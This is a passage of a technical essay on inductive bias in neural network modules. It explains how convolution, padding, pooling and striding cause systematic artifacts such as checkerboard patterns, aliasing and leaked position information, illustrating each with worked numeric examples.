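# Inductive Bias in Neural Network Modules and the Artifacts of Mismatched Operations

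## What inductive bias, modules and artifacts are

A neural network consists of modules, each of which performs one type of operation, such as convolution, pooling or attention, on the numbers it receives. Training sets a module's weights but does not change its type of operation. A module therefore computes a certain kind of function whatever its weights are, and that kind of function suits some signals and tasks better than others. When the fit is poor, the operation can leave a regular pattern of its own in the network's output, its internal maps or its gradients (the derivatives that training and many interpretation methods rely on).

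The checkerboard pattern in early generated images is the standard example. Around 2015 and 2016, many image-generating networks produced a fine grid of lighter and darker pixels, usually worst in areas of strong color. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced much of it to the module that enlarged the image, a transposed convolution, which can write to some output pixels more often than to others. When they replaced it with a module that resizes the image by a fixed rule and then applies an ordinary convolution, the grid disappeared. They also found that untrained generators with random weights produced the grid with transposed convolutions but not with the replacement, so neither the training images nor the training procedure could have caused it.

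### Inductive bias

The usual definition of bias comes from Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Researchers now call this "inductive bias". Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, quotes the definition and adds that Mitchell proved a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorize.

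Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of why a learner needs an inductive bias. An unknown function f maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. The learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also passes through all three points, because the added product is zero there. With arithmetic that wraps around at 19, as a clock's does at 12, the cubic gives f(0) = 9.

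The three points leave 16 inputs undetermined, each with 19 possible values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the points. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions assign any given value to f(0). A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore give each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw any data.

Belonging to a smaller family does not by itself favor the line. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b here, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, including the troublesome cubic. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience does not settle the choice either, because going from earlier problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

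Learning requires some assumptions from outside the data, and in a neural network some of these come from the modules. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists several modules with the property each one builds in. Convolution builds in equivariance over space. Soft attention, which forms weighted averages of its inputs, builds in equivariance over permutations, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

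### Other things called bias

The bias term of a layer is a learned parameter that the layer adds to its weighted sum. Odena and colleagues note that it makes the average color easy for an image generator to output. The term shares only its name with inductive bias in Mitchell's sense.

Statistical bias is the difference between the true value and an estimator's average over many possible training sets. Ting equates high statistical bias with underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture real patterns. A strong inductive bias produces high statistical bias only when its assumptions are wrong for the problem. In the example above, a learner restricted to lines has no statistical bias if the true function is f(x) = x, but a lot if it is the cubic.

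Social bias is unequal treatment of groups of people. It is a property of outcomes, though an inductive bias can contribute to it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple functions may do harm even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is harder to set apart because its preferences do satisfy Mitchell's definition. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two optimizers, gradient descent and Adam, on two-layer networks that learn to separate synthetic clusters of points. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary with a smaller margin than it could have had, while Adam learns a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. The networks have the same modules in both cases,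 so the difference comes from the optimizer.

Researchers at first attributed trained networks' preference for simple functions mostly to the optimizer. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, reviews later work that attributes part of it to the architecture, for instance to normalization layers and to ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. *Neural Redshift* (2024) separates the two influences by examining untrained networks with random weights, and reports that common architectures favor slowly varying functions even then. Odena and colleagues ran a similar test with untrained image generators. Anything that appears at random weights comes from the architecture or the rule for drawing the weights, not from the optimizer.

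### Hard and soft bias

A hard bias makes some functions impossible to represent, while a soft bias leaves every function available but makes some easier to reach than others. Convolution is the usual example of a hard bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to get a convolution from a fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, by removing most of the weights and forcing the remaining ones to be equal at every position. The resulting layer cannot apply one filter in the top left corner and a different one in the center, no matter how much data it is trained on. A soft version would keep all the original weights and add a penalty to the training objective, both on the weights that a convolution lacks and on differences between the weights that it would share. Enough data can outweigh this penalty, so the layer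 could still learn different filters at different positions.

Polynomials show the same contrast. Limiting f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ to degree 2 is a hard bias. Allowing degree 15 but adding a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1, is a soft bias, since it penalizes higher powers more. The fit then uses higher terms only as the data require, leaving their coefficients at zero if the data lie on a straight line. Wilson compared a degree-2 polynomial, a plain degree-15 polynomial and a penalized degree-15 polynomial on three problems of differing complexity. The penalized one matched or outperformed the others at every training set size. A more familiar soft bias is weight decay, a penalty on large weights of any kind, which *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists among its canonical examples.

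The harm a wrong hard bias can do has long been clear. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that if a learner's fixed language for describing concepts is unsuitable, the right concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. Wilson goes further and holds that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The evidence includes residual pathway priors, which turn a hard symmetry constraint into a preference. They often did as well as the hard constraint when the symmetry was exact, and significantly better when it was only approximate or absent.

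Rawski and Heinz reject the distinction, objecting that every learner has some hard limit, if only because none can entertain an uncomputable hypothesis. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) agrees that this is trivially true but replies that in large networks the hard limits matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. That seems right for whole networks, but less obviously so for single modules, whose hard limits are often easy to write down and have visible consequences.

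Soft biases have visible consequences too. A transposed convolution can in principle learn weights that cancel its uneven writing and prevent the checkerboard, but Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to learn such weights completely. A bias that is hard by design can also fail in practice. Wilson cites the finding that trained vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, can be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, even though only the latter have that property built in. The reason is aliasing, which requires some signal processing to explain.

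### Samples, frequency and aliasing

A digital signal is a list of samples, x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, usually taken at equal spacing from something continuous, such as air pressure over time or brightness along a row of an image. A network's internal maps are also digital signals. Frequency measures how fast the values oscillate, here in cycles per sample.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites N samples as a sum of N waves. In the convention that Roesler (2026), in *Signal Processing Story Sheet*, uses, the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the N samples is

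X(k) = (1/N) Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

For k = 0 the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so X(0) is the mean of the samples. This is the constant, or zero-frequency, component. The highest-frequency wave changes sign at every sample, which is half a cycle per sample. (Values of k above N/2 stand for negative frequencies.) The signal 3, 1, 3, 1 is the sum of a constant 2 and the alternating wave 1, −1, 1, −1, so its transform is X(0) = 2 and X(2) = 1, with zeros elsewhere. A row of pixels in a checkerboard alternates in the same way.

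Rowell (2008), in *Sampling and the Discrete Fourier Transform*, points out that infinitely many functions pass through any given set of samples, as in the three-point problem. The sampling theorem gives a condition under which only one of them remains possible. In Shannon's version (1949), from *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, a function with no frequencies above W cycles per second is completely determined by its values at points 1/(2W) seconds apart. The samples cannot confirm that this condition holds. One has to know or assume it beforehand, so it works much like an inductive bias. Rowell, however, requires strictly more than two samples per cycle, because a wave sampled exactly twice per cycle may be zero at every sample and so be indistinguishable from no signal.

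Aliasing makes a high frequency look like a lower one when the sampling is too coarse. The table gives two cosine waves over eight samples.

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wave (3 cycles) | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Slow wave (1 cycle) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

A module's stride is the step between the positions at which it reads or writes. If a module with a stride of 2 keeps every second value, both rows become 1, 0, −1, 0, so no later computation can distinguish the two waves. In general, sampling at intervals of ΔT gives identical samples for the angular frequencies a and a + 2πm/ΔT, for any whole number m.

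Keeping every second value distorts the fastest wave most. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes the constant 1, 1, 1, or −1, −1, −1 if sampling starts one value later. The rapid alternation has turned into a change of overall level, whose sign depends on the starting point. Preventing this requires a low-pass filter before the sampling, to weaken the frequencies that the coarser grid cannot represent. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, notes that the common downsampling modules do not follow the sampling theorem.

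Convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbors, y(n) = Σ h(m) x(n − m), where the weights h form the kernel. (Neural networks usually use x(n + m) instead, which only mirrors the kernel.) The spectrum of the output is the spectrum of the kernel times the spectrum of the input, Y = H · X, up to a constant that depends on the convention. For example, the kernel ½, ½ averages neighboring values, so it turns 3, 1, 3, 1 into 2, 2, 2, 2 when the ends are joined in a circle. It keeps the mean and removes the alternation because its response is 1 at zero frequency and 0 at half a cycle per sample.

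A convolution with a stride of 1 can therefore strengthen, weaken or delay a frequency already present in its input, but cannot create a new one. For finite signals, this is exact only if the ends wrap around, and the edges of an image do not. New frequencies must come from something else, such as a change of sampling rate or a nonlinear function like ReLU.

### Shift equivariance and invariance

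Write S for a shift by d samples, so that (Sx)(n) = x(n − d). A function f is shift equivariant if

f(Sx) = S f(x)

for every signal x and every shift d: shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. It is shift invariant if

f(Sx) = f(x),

so that the shift leaves the output unchanged. Apart from edge effects, a convolution with a stride of 1 is equivariant, and taking the mean of all samples is invariant. Equivariance suits a task such as outlining an animal in a photograph, where the outline should move with the animal. Invariance suits naming the animal. Courses in signal processing use a confusing vocabulary here, since what Roesler and others call "time-invariance" is equivariance in the sense above.

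Keeping every second sample is neither, as the alternating sequence showed. However, shifting the input by 2, 4 or 6 samples does shift the shorter output by 1, 2 or 3. Zhang calls this kind of equivariance periodic, meaning that once the output is stretched back to the input's resolution, equivariance holds for shifts that are multiples of some number N and may fail for other shifts.

Cameras do not move by whole pixels, so the definition also needs shifts by a fraction of a sample. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, supply them through the sampling theorem. They take the unique band-limited function z that passes through the samples, shift that, and sample it again: the shifted signal is z(nT + Δ), where T is the sample spacing and Δ can be any real number. Their measurements show that the two kinds of shift really do come apart. A small vision transformer, XCiT-Nano, kept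 its classification of an image after a random whole-pixel shift 83.7% of the time, and after a half-pixel shift 82.0% of the time. An adaptive sampling method raised the whole-pixel figure to 100% but the half-pixel figure only to 87.5%. With filters against aliasing throughout, the same architecture reached 99.2% and 98.7%. (All these shifts were cyclic: pixels that left one edge came back at the opposite one.)

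### Systematic artifacts and operational meaning

A systematic artifact is an unwanted pattern that recurs across inputs and whose form depends on the operation, not on the content. Shannon made the same distinction for communication channels, between distortion, which is a fixed operation on the signal, and noise, which is statistical and unpredictable. Similarly, the JCGM, the joint committee that publishes the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably in repeated measurements. The rest is random error. Averaging a thousand generated pictures helps to tell the two apart, because random errors mostly cancel while a grid tied to fixed pixel positions remains.

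Shannon added that distortion can in principle be corrected by applying the inverse operation, but this works only if an inverse exists. Aliasing, though a fixed operation, maps the fast wave and the slow wave in the table to the same four numbers, so the original wave cannot be recovered from them even when the operation is known exactly.

A recurring pattern is not necessarily a systematic artifact, because spurious patterns in the dataset also recur. Suppose every photograph in a training set carries the same watermark. A generator trained on the set will probably reproduce it, and averaging will not remove it. But the watermark's shape comes from the photographs, so no one could predict it from the network's kernel sizes and strides alone. Retraining on clean photographs would remove the watermark but not the checkerboard, which requires a different module.

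Some artifacts depend on both the operation and training. A transposed convolution whose kernel size is a multiple of its stride writes equally often to every position, except near the edges, so it has no built-in grid. But Odena and colleagues report that networks with such modules often learn kernels that produce a similar, milder pattern, which the operation makes easy to represent.

To predict an artifact, one has to know a module's operational meaning, which is what it computes from its inputs for any weights, as opposed to what its designer meant it for. Names are a poor guide to this. Transposed convolution places copies of its kernel in the output, each scaled by one input value, and adds them where they overlap. It is also called "deconvolution", which in signal processing means undoing a convolution, but the module doesn't do that. A set of lecture slides by Batra lists "deconvolution"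 among the operation's names and marks it as a bad one. Descriptions by purpose are also a poor guide. "Edge detector" describes a convolution only when it has certain weights, whereas "the same weighted sum at every position" describes it with any weights, including those of a blur or a random kernel.

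## Convolution: the assumptions of locality and shared weights

The two constraints that turn a fully connected layer into a convolution are called locality (each output depends only on nearby inputs) and weight sharing (every output uses the same weights). Both constraints are easy to see in matrix form. Take five samples and a kernel with the weights a, b and c, so that

y(n) = a x(n − 1) + b x(n) + c x(n + 1),

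with zeros standing in for the missing neighbors at the two ends. Each row of the table holds the weights for one output.

| | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | x(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(0) | b | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(1) | a | b | c | 0 | 0 |
| y(2) | 0 | a | b | c | 0 |
| y(3) | 0 | 0 | a | b | c |
| y(4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b |

A fully connected layer could have 25 different numbers here. Locality puts the zeros in the corners, and weight sharing makes every diagonal constant. An image works the same way once its rows are joined into one long list. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes out the matrix for a 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 image. It has 64 entries, of which 28 are zeros and the rest use only nine different weights.

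The savings grow quickly with image size. The next table shows the number of independent weights, excluding biases, in a layer that turns a 28×28 grayscale image into a map of the same size.

| Constraints | Independent weights |
|---|---|
| None (fully connected) | 614,656 |
| Locality only, 3×3 neighborhoods | 6,724 |
| Weight sharing only | 3,025 |
| Both (convolution) | 9 |

Weight sharing alone leaves one weight for each of the 55 × 55 possible offsets between an input pixel and an output pixel.

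Weight sharing is also what makes the layer shift equivariant. If the weight from input k to output i depends only on the offset, it has the form h(k − i). Shifting the input by d replaces x(k) with x(k − d), so output i becomes

Σₖ h(k − i) x(k − d) = Σₘ h(m − (i − d)) x(m) = y(i − d),

where m = k − d. This is the old output, shifted by d. The converse also holds, as Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a textbook chapter, shows. An input with a single 1 at position k produces column k of the matrix, so equivariance forces each column to be a shifted copy of the one before it. The derivation needs a signal without ends, either infinite or closed into a circle. Locality plays no part in it. The textbook Geometric Deep Learning treats locality as a separate assumption, without which the number of weights would grow with the size of the signal.

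### The receptive field

The receptive field of an output is the part of the network's input that can affect it. One layer with a kernel three samples wide has a receptive field of 3, and each further layer adds one sample on each side. L layers with kernels of width k therefore cover 1 + L(k − 1) samples. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) point out in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that two 3×3 layers cover the same area as one 5×5 layer. The two layers use 18 weights instead of 25.

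At this rate a network would need 112 layers to span the 224 pixels of a typical input from ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for training classifiers. Strides greater than 1 make the receptive field grow faster, because one step in a downsampled map corresponds to several pixels of the input. Five layers with kernels of width 3 cover 11 pixels with a stride of 1 but 63 with a stride of 2. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) write in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that receptive fields in current networks are typically several times the size of the image. Locality therefore strictly limits a single convolution but only biases a deep network, because distant pixels can interact after enough layers.

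### What the two constraints assume about a signal

Locality is the assumption that nearby values are related. A fully connected network doesn't make this assumption, so it could learn just as well if the pixels of every training image were shuffled in the same way. It would only need its first-layer weights in a different order (Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* makes this point). A convolutional network would perform worse, because each kernel would cover pixels from unrelated parts of the picture.

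Assuming locality can help a lot when the function to be learned is itself local. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) found that convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width then avoid the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger. But *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) argues that the focus on local features can make these networks miss signals spread across the whole input.

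Weight sharing assumes that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in an image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple test in which a network learns to tell plus signs from circles near the center of the image, then is tested on shapes in the corners. A small convolutional network that ends by taking the maximum of each feature map scored 100% on both sets. The assumption is only roughly true in photographs, because the sky is usually at the top and sofas are usually near the bottom.

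### The deep image prior

These assumptions have an effect even without a training set. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, took a convolutional network f with random weights θ, gave it a fixed array of noise z as input, and used gradient descent to minimize

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

for a single target image x₀. The network never saw another image. It had two million weights, enough to reproduce almost any target eventually.

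The four targets were a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two. The shuffled picture is the most informative target because it differs from the photograph only in the arrangement of its pixels. The network must therefore favor images in which neighboring pixels are related.

This makes the network useful for removing noise if one stops optimizing early. On nine standard color images with added noise, the method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 29.22 decibels after 1,800 steps. Averaging over late steps and over two runs raised this to 31.00, compared with 31.42 and 30.26 for two popular methods that also need no training data. On a heavily compressed JPEG, the network had removed the blocks and halos after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 it was overfitting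 to the damaged picture. The preference for natural images is thus a soft bias, which enough optimization overcomes. A review by Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, still lists overfitting as the method's well-known limitation.

Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early acts as a low-pass filter. It is less clear how much of this is due to convolution itself. *Deep Decoder* (2018) presents an untrained generator that is not convolutional but still removes noise, because it has too few weights to fit much of the noise. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) examines a version that has plenty of weights but no trainable filters wider than one pixel, and it still fits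 a photograph in far fewer steps than noise. In such a network, only fixed operations, such as the interpolation that enlarges the maps, link neighboring pixels. Locality therefore seems to matter more than trainable kernels.

The architecture also has to suit the image. *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026) cites earlier advice to use shallow, wide networks for finely textured images and deep, narrow ones for coarse images. Depth here means the number of downsampling and upsampling steps, so the advice makes sense if repeated upsampling smooths the output.

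### From coordinates to pixels

Weight sharing is poorly suited to tasks whose answer is a position. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained networks to take a pair of coordinates (x, y) and light up the corresponding pixel of a 64×64 canvas. In one version of the experiment, they trained on a random 80% of the 3,136 possible positions and tested on the rest, so every test pixel had training pixels close by. In the other, they trained on three quadrants of the canvas and tested on the fourth.

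Their remedy, CoordConv, adds two constant channels to a convolution's input. One holds each pixel's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to run from −1 to 1.

| | Convolutional network | With CoordConv |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, random positions | 86% at best | 100% |
| Test accuracy, unseen quadrant | almost 0% | 100% |
| Number of weights | about 200,000 | about 7,500 |
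| Training time | over an hour | 10 to 20 seconds |

Larger convolutional networks, with up to 1.6 million weights, did no better.

Equivariance makes this task awkward. If x and y are copied to every pixel of the canvas, the input looks the same after any shift, so the output of an equivariant network must also look the same and cannot single out a pixel. The networks in the experiment got around this limit by starting from a single position and doubling the resolution six times with transposed convolutions. They could then represent the training answers, and the largest ones memorized them. But neighboring pixels may come from different branches of this doubling, which is probably why what the networks learned about one pixel carried over so poorly to the next. With coordinate channels, one small function with shared weights can run at every pixel and check whether that pixel's coordinates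 match the requested ones. CoordConv turns equivariance from a hard bias into a soft one, because training can set the weights on the coordinates to zero and recover an ordinary convolution.

The reverse task, finding the coordinates of a single white pixel, gave similar results. A convolutional network with 85,000 weights was accurate to within half a pixel on random positions but failed on the unseen quadrant. A CoordConv network with 900 weights succeeded on both.

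Piekniewski (2018), in *Autopsy of a deep learning paper*, called the result trivial. He wrote a short program that, given the coordinate channels, finds the white pixel without training, using one convolution, one rectification, a sum and a subtraction. This is a fair objection to presenting CoordConv as a discovery, but it does not affect the finding that ordinary convolutional networks do badly without the channels. If anything, the program confirms how well the channels suit the task.

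He also mocked the ImageNet experiment, which used 100 graphics processors and improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.04%. Liu and colleagues had expected little improvement on that task, because an object's label does not depend on its position. Their gains were larger on tasks where position matters. When a network drew boxes around scattered digits, the overlap with the correct boxes improved by 24%, and agents playing Atari did better in six of nine games and slightly worse in one.

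*GeoPos* (2024) argues that networks with raw coordinate channels learn to associate features with absolute positions in the image when only their relative positions should matter. It proposes shifting the coordinates randomly during training, and proves that a single channel can replace several.

CoordConv is still used where absolute position matters. *Parameter conditioned interpretable U-Net surrogate model for data-driven predictions of convection-diffusion-reaction processes* (2026) adds coordinate channels to a network that imitates a physical simulation, because boundary conditions make the solution vary across the domain. *Signal Intensity-weighted coordinate channels improve learning stability and generalisation* (2025) weights the coordinates by signal intensity, and reports faster training and better generalization than plain CoordConv in locating cell nuclei and changes in heart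 recordings.

### How zero padding reveals position

Most convolutional networks get position information from zero padding, even without coordinate channels. A 3×3 kernel needs neighbors on all sides, so without padding each layer would shrink the map by two pixels in height and width. The usual solution is to surround the map with zeros. In the first table of this section, the top row lacks a and the bottom row lacks c because those weights would multiply padding zeros. The outputs at the two ends therefore follow a different rule from the others, so exact equivariance is lost even with a stride of 1.

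The effect spreads inward. Take a constant signal of seven ones and apply the kernel 1, 1, 1 three times with zero padding.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

After three layers, each value gives the exact distance to the nearest end, although the input contained no information about position. If the signal wrapped around in a circle, every value in layer 3 would be 27.

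A very small network can exploit this. Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same image patch at either the top left or the bottom right of a black image. A network with a single 5×5 kernel, zero padding, ReLU and a global maximum learned to distinguish the two positions perfectly, though in theory it is shift invariant. In one dimension, for example, a kernel can copy every value one step to the left. A bright pixel at the left end then falls off the map, so the maximum is 0, while a bright pixel at the right end stays on the map.

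They then surrounded the images with wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, could still learn to tell the two positions apart when they were 128 pixels from the edge. No pixel in a 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position information can reach the whole picture. BagNet, whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide, failed at long distances.

Islam and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers encode position without being trained to do so. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG and ResNet, and trained only a small readout layer on their internal maps. For every image, the readout had to produce the same target map, which brightens steadily from left to right. With natural images, the rank correlation between the readout's output and the target was 0.742 for VGG and 0.933 for ResNet, but only 0.012 when the readout received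 the images directly. With blank white images, the correlations for the two networks rose to 0.873 and 0.994, so the position information cannot have come from the image content.

Removing the padding from VGG lowered its correlation to 0.381, and adding one ring of zeros to the readout alone raised the readout's correlation from 0.012 to 0.274. Zero padding is clearly a major source of position information. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) goes further and concludes that a lack of padding precludes position encoding, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.381 that VGG retained without padding.

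The position information also seems useful. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG from scratch to label every pixel of an image by object type, it scored 23.1% with zero padding and 12.3% without. But padding also affects how often each pixel is used. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an interior pixel takes part in nine applications of a 3×3 kernel, while a corner pixel takes part in four with zero padding and one without. Over many layers, a network without padding makes little use of the outer parts of the image, which could account for much of the drop in score.

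### Position in image generators

The same mechanism appears in much newer models. Stable Diffusion generates pictures by removing noise step by step with a U-Net, a network of convolution and attention layers. Versions 1 and 2 give the U-Net no explicit information about position, and the attention layers treat all orderings of their inputs alike. In *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore concluded that position information must come from the zero padding. Inserting strips of zeros in the middle of the internal maps split the picture into separate scenes, which showed either sky or sea and land, depending on which side the zeros were on. Replacing the zero padding with reflected, repeated or wrapped-around values produced layouts that no longer made sense.

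That last test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model learned its weights with zeros at the edges, and any unfamiliar values there might have disrupted it. A linear readout gives more direct evidence. Its error in recovering position was 0.006 with zero padding and 0.033 with wrap-around padding, compared with 0.077 for random features.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why Stable Diffusion tends to repeat objects and jumble the layout when it makes pictures larger than those it was trained on. The center of a larger picture is further from the edges, so the position signal does not reach it properly. In the central 512×512 pixels of a 1024×1024 picture, the readout error rose to 0.039. Adding soft artificial boundaries inside the map reduced the error to 0.010 and made the layouts more orderly, without retraining.

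Position information in these internal maps can mislead people who use them for other purposes. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) predicted a location's row and column with over 90% accuracy from the lower blocks of the U-Net. They also found that the corners of unrelated images had unusually similar internal vectors. To rule out similar content as the cause, they compared the same image regions when they were at the corner of the input and when they were not. Researchers often match objects between two pictures by looking for similar vectors, so two places may match simply because both are at the upper left. Loos and Linhardt leave the cause open, but padding seems the most likely one.

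### Blind spots

Padding can also make a network miss objects. Alsallakh and colleagues investigated a traffic light detector that found a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. They fed the detector a black image to remove all content. The feature map after the first layer was constant, as expected. From the second layer on, the edges stood out because bias terms had raised the map above zero while the padding around it stayed at zero. These deviations thickened with each layer and became lines that moved inward.

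These lines made the detector more likely to predict "background" in a band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light in the band scored 7%, far too low to count as a detection, but shifting the image up or down restored a high score. The lines are a systematic artifact because they appear regardless of the scene, although their strength depends on the learned weights.

Part of the problem is that some image sizes make the kernel use the padding unevenly. Many classifiers downsample with a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 2 and one ring of zeros around the input. On a row of 224 pixels, numbered 0 to 223, the kernel first covers positions −1, 0 and 1, and last covers 221, 222 and 223. It uses the zero on the left but not the one on the right. With 225 pixels, it uses both. Training on 224×224 images therefore exposes the kernels to more zeros at the top and left than at the bottom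 and right, and some of them become lopsided. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on images enlarged to 225×225 without any new content. The kernels became more symmetric, and accuracy rose by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points.

### Choosing what lies outside the frame

Every padding rule is an assumption about what lies beyond the edge of the image, and zeros are usually a poor assumption for photographs. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the traffic light detector to symmetric padding, which mirrors the pixels at the edge, it could detect lights in its former blind spots.

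In physical simulations, the guess can be based on the physics. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) pads the top of the domain with zeros, because the simulated quantities should be close to zero there, and repeats the edge values at the bottom, where the metal should continue unchanged. But in *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025), both zeros and repeated values caused errors at the boundary, which grew into artificial bubbles of hot rock that rose and destabilized the solution. The remedy was to learn separate filters for the edges and corners.

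The gains are smaller for photographs. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) reports that filling the border with values predicted from nearby pixels produces slightly better enlarged images than filling it with zeros. The networks learned to compensate for most of the error near the edges under every padding method, but compensating for zeros probably used more of their capacity.

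Better padding may also remove information that a network uses. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone controller in which different parts of the image correspond to different flight paths. Removing its explicit position input hardly affected performance, which the paper attributes to position information leaking in through the zero padding. Replacing the zeros might therefore require restoring the position input.

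Position information may be most valuable during training. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) adds an explicit position signal to equivariant networks and gradually reduces it to zero by the end of training. On the alias-free vision transformer of Michaeli and Soudry, this improved accuracy while keeping the consistency under shifts that the architecture was built for. Leaving such a signal in can make a network fail on transformed inputs. Among networks tested on three-dimensional shapes, one that kept its fixed frame of reference had the highest accuracy on ordinary test data, 88.0%, but fell to 14.8% when the shapes were randomly rotated.

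## Pooling and striding: how downsampling breaks shift equivariance

Downsampling disturbs shift equivariance everywhere, even in a signal that wraps around and has no edges, whereas zero padding disturbs it from the edges inward. Classifiers downsample anyway because smaller maps need less memory and computation and let each later kernel cover more of the image. ResNet50, for example, halves the resolution five times, from 224 pixels to 7.

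Three modules do most of this work. The table describes them for a window of k values and a stride of s.

| Module | Output y(n) | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | largest of x(sn), …, x(sn + k − 1) | the smaller values, and the position of the largest |
| Average pooling | mean of the same values | all differences within the window |
| Strided convolution | Σ h(m) x(sn + m) | the outputs at the positions in between |

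Max pooling keeps only the strongest response in each window and discards its position, on the assumption that neither the position nor the weaker responses matter. Average pooling is based on the assumption that only the overall level matters, so it dilutes a single strong response among zeros. A strided convolution skips some outputs on the assumption that they resemble the ones it computes, which is reasonable only if the outputs vary slowly. Early convolutional networks used average pooling. Max pooling replaced it because it gave better results, and newer networks such as ResNet downsample mostly with strided convolutions.

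### A shift of one step

Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, with a stride of 1, and the second keeps every s-th result. The first step is shift equivariant because it applies the same rule everywhere, so any loss of shift equivariance must come from the second.

This example uses the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with its ends joined, a window covering each position and its right neighbor, and a stride of 2.

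| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense maximum, blurred | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Ordinary max pooling keeps the even positions of the second row, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input moves one step to the left, pooling keeps the values from the odd positions instead, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern disappears and the mean doubles. The dense maximum has a mean of 0.75 and contains an alternating wave of amplitude 0.25. Downsampling aliases this wave into the mean, giving 0.5 without the shift and 1 with it.

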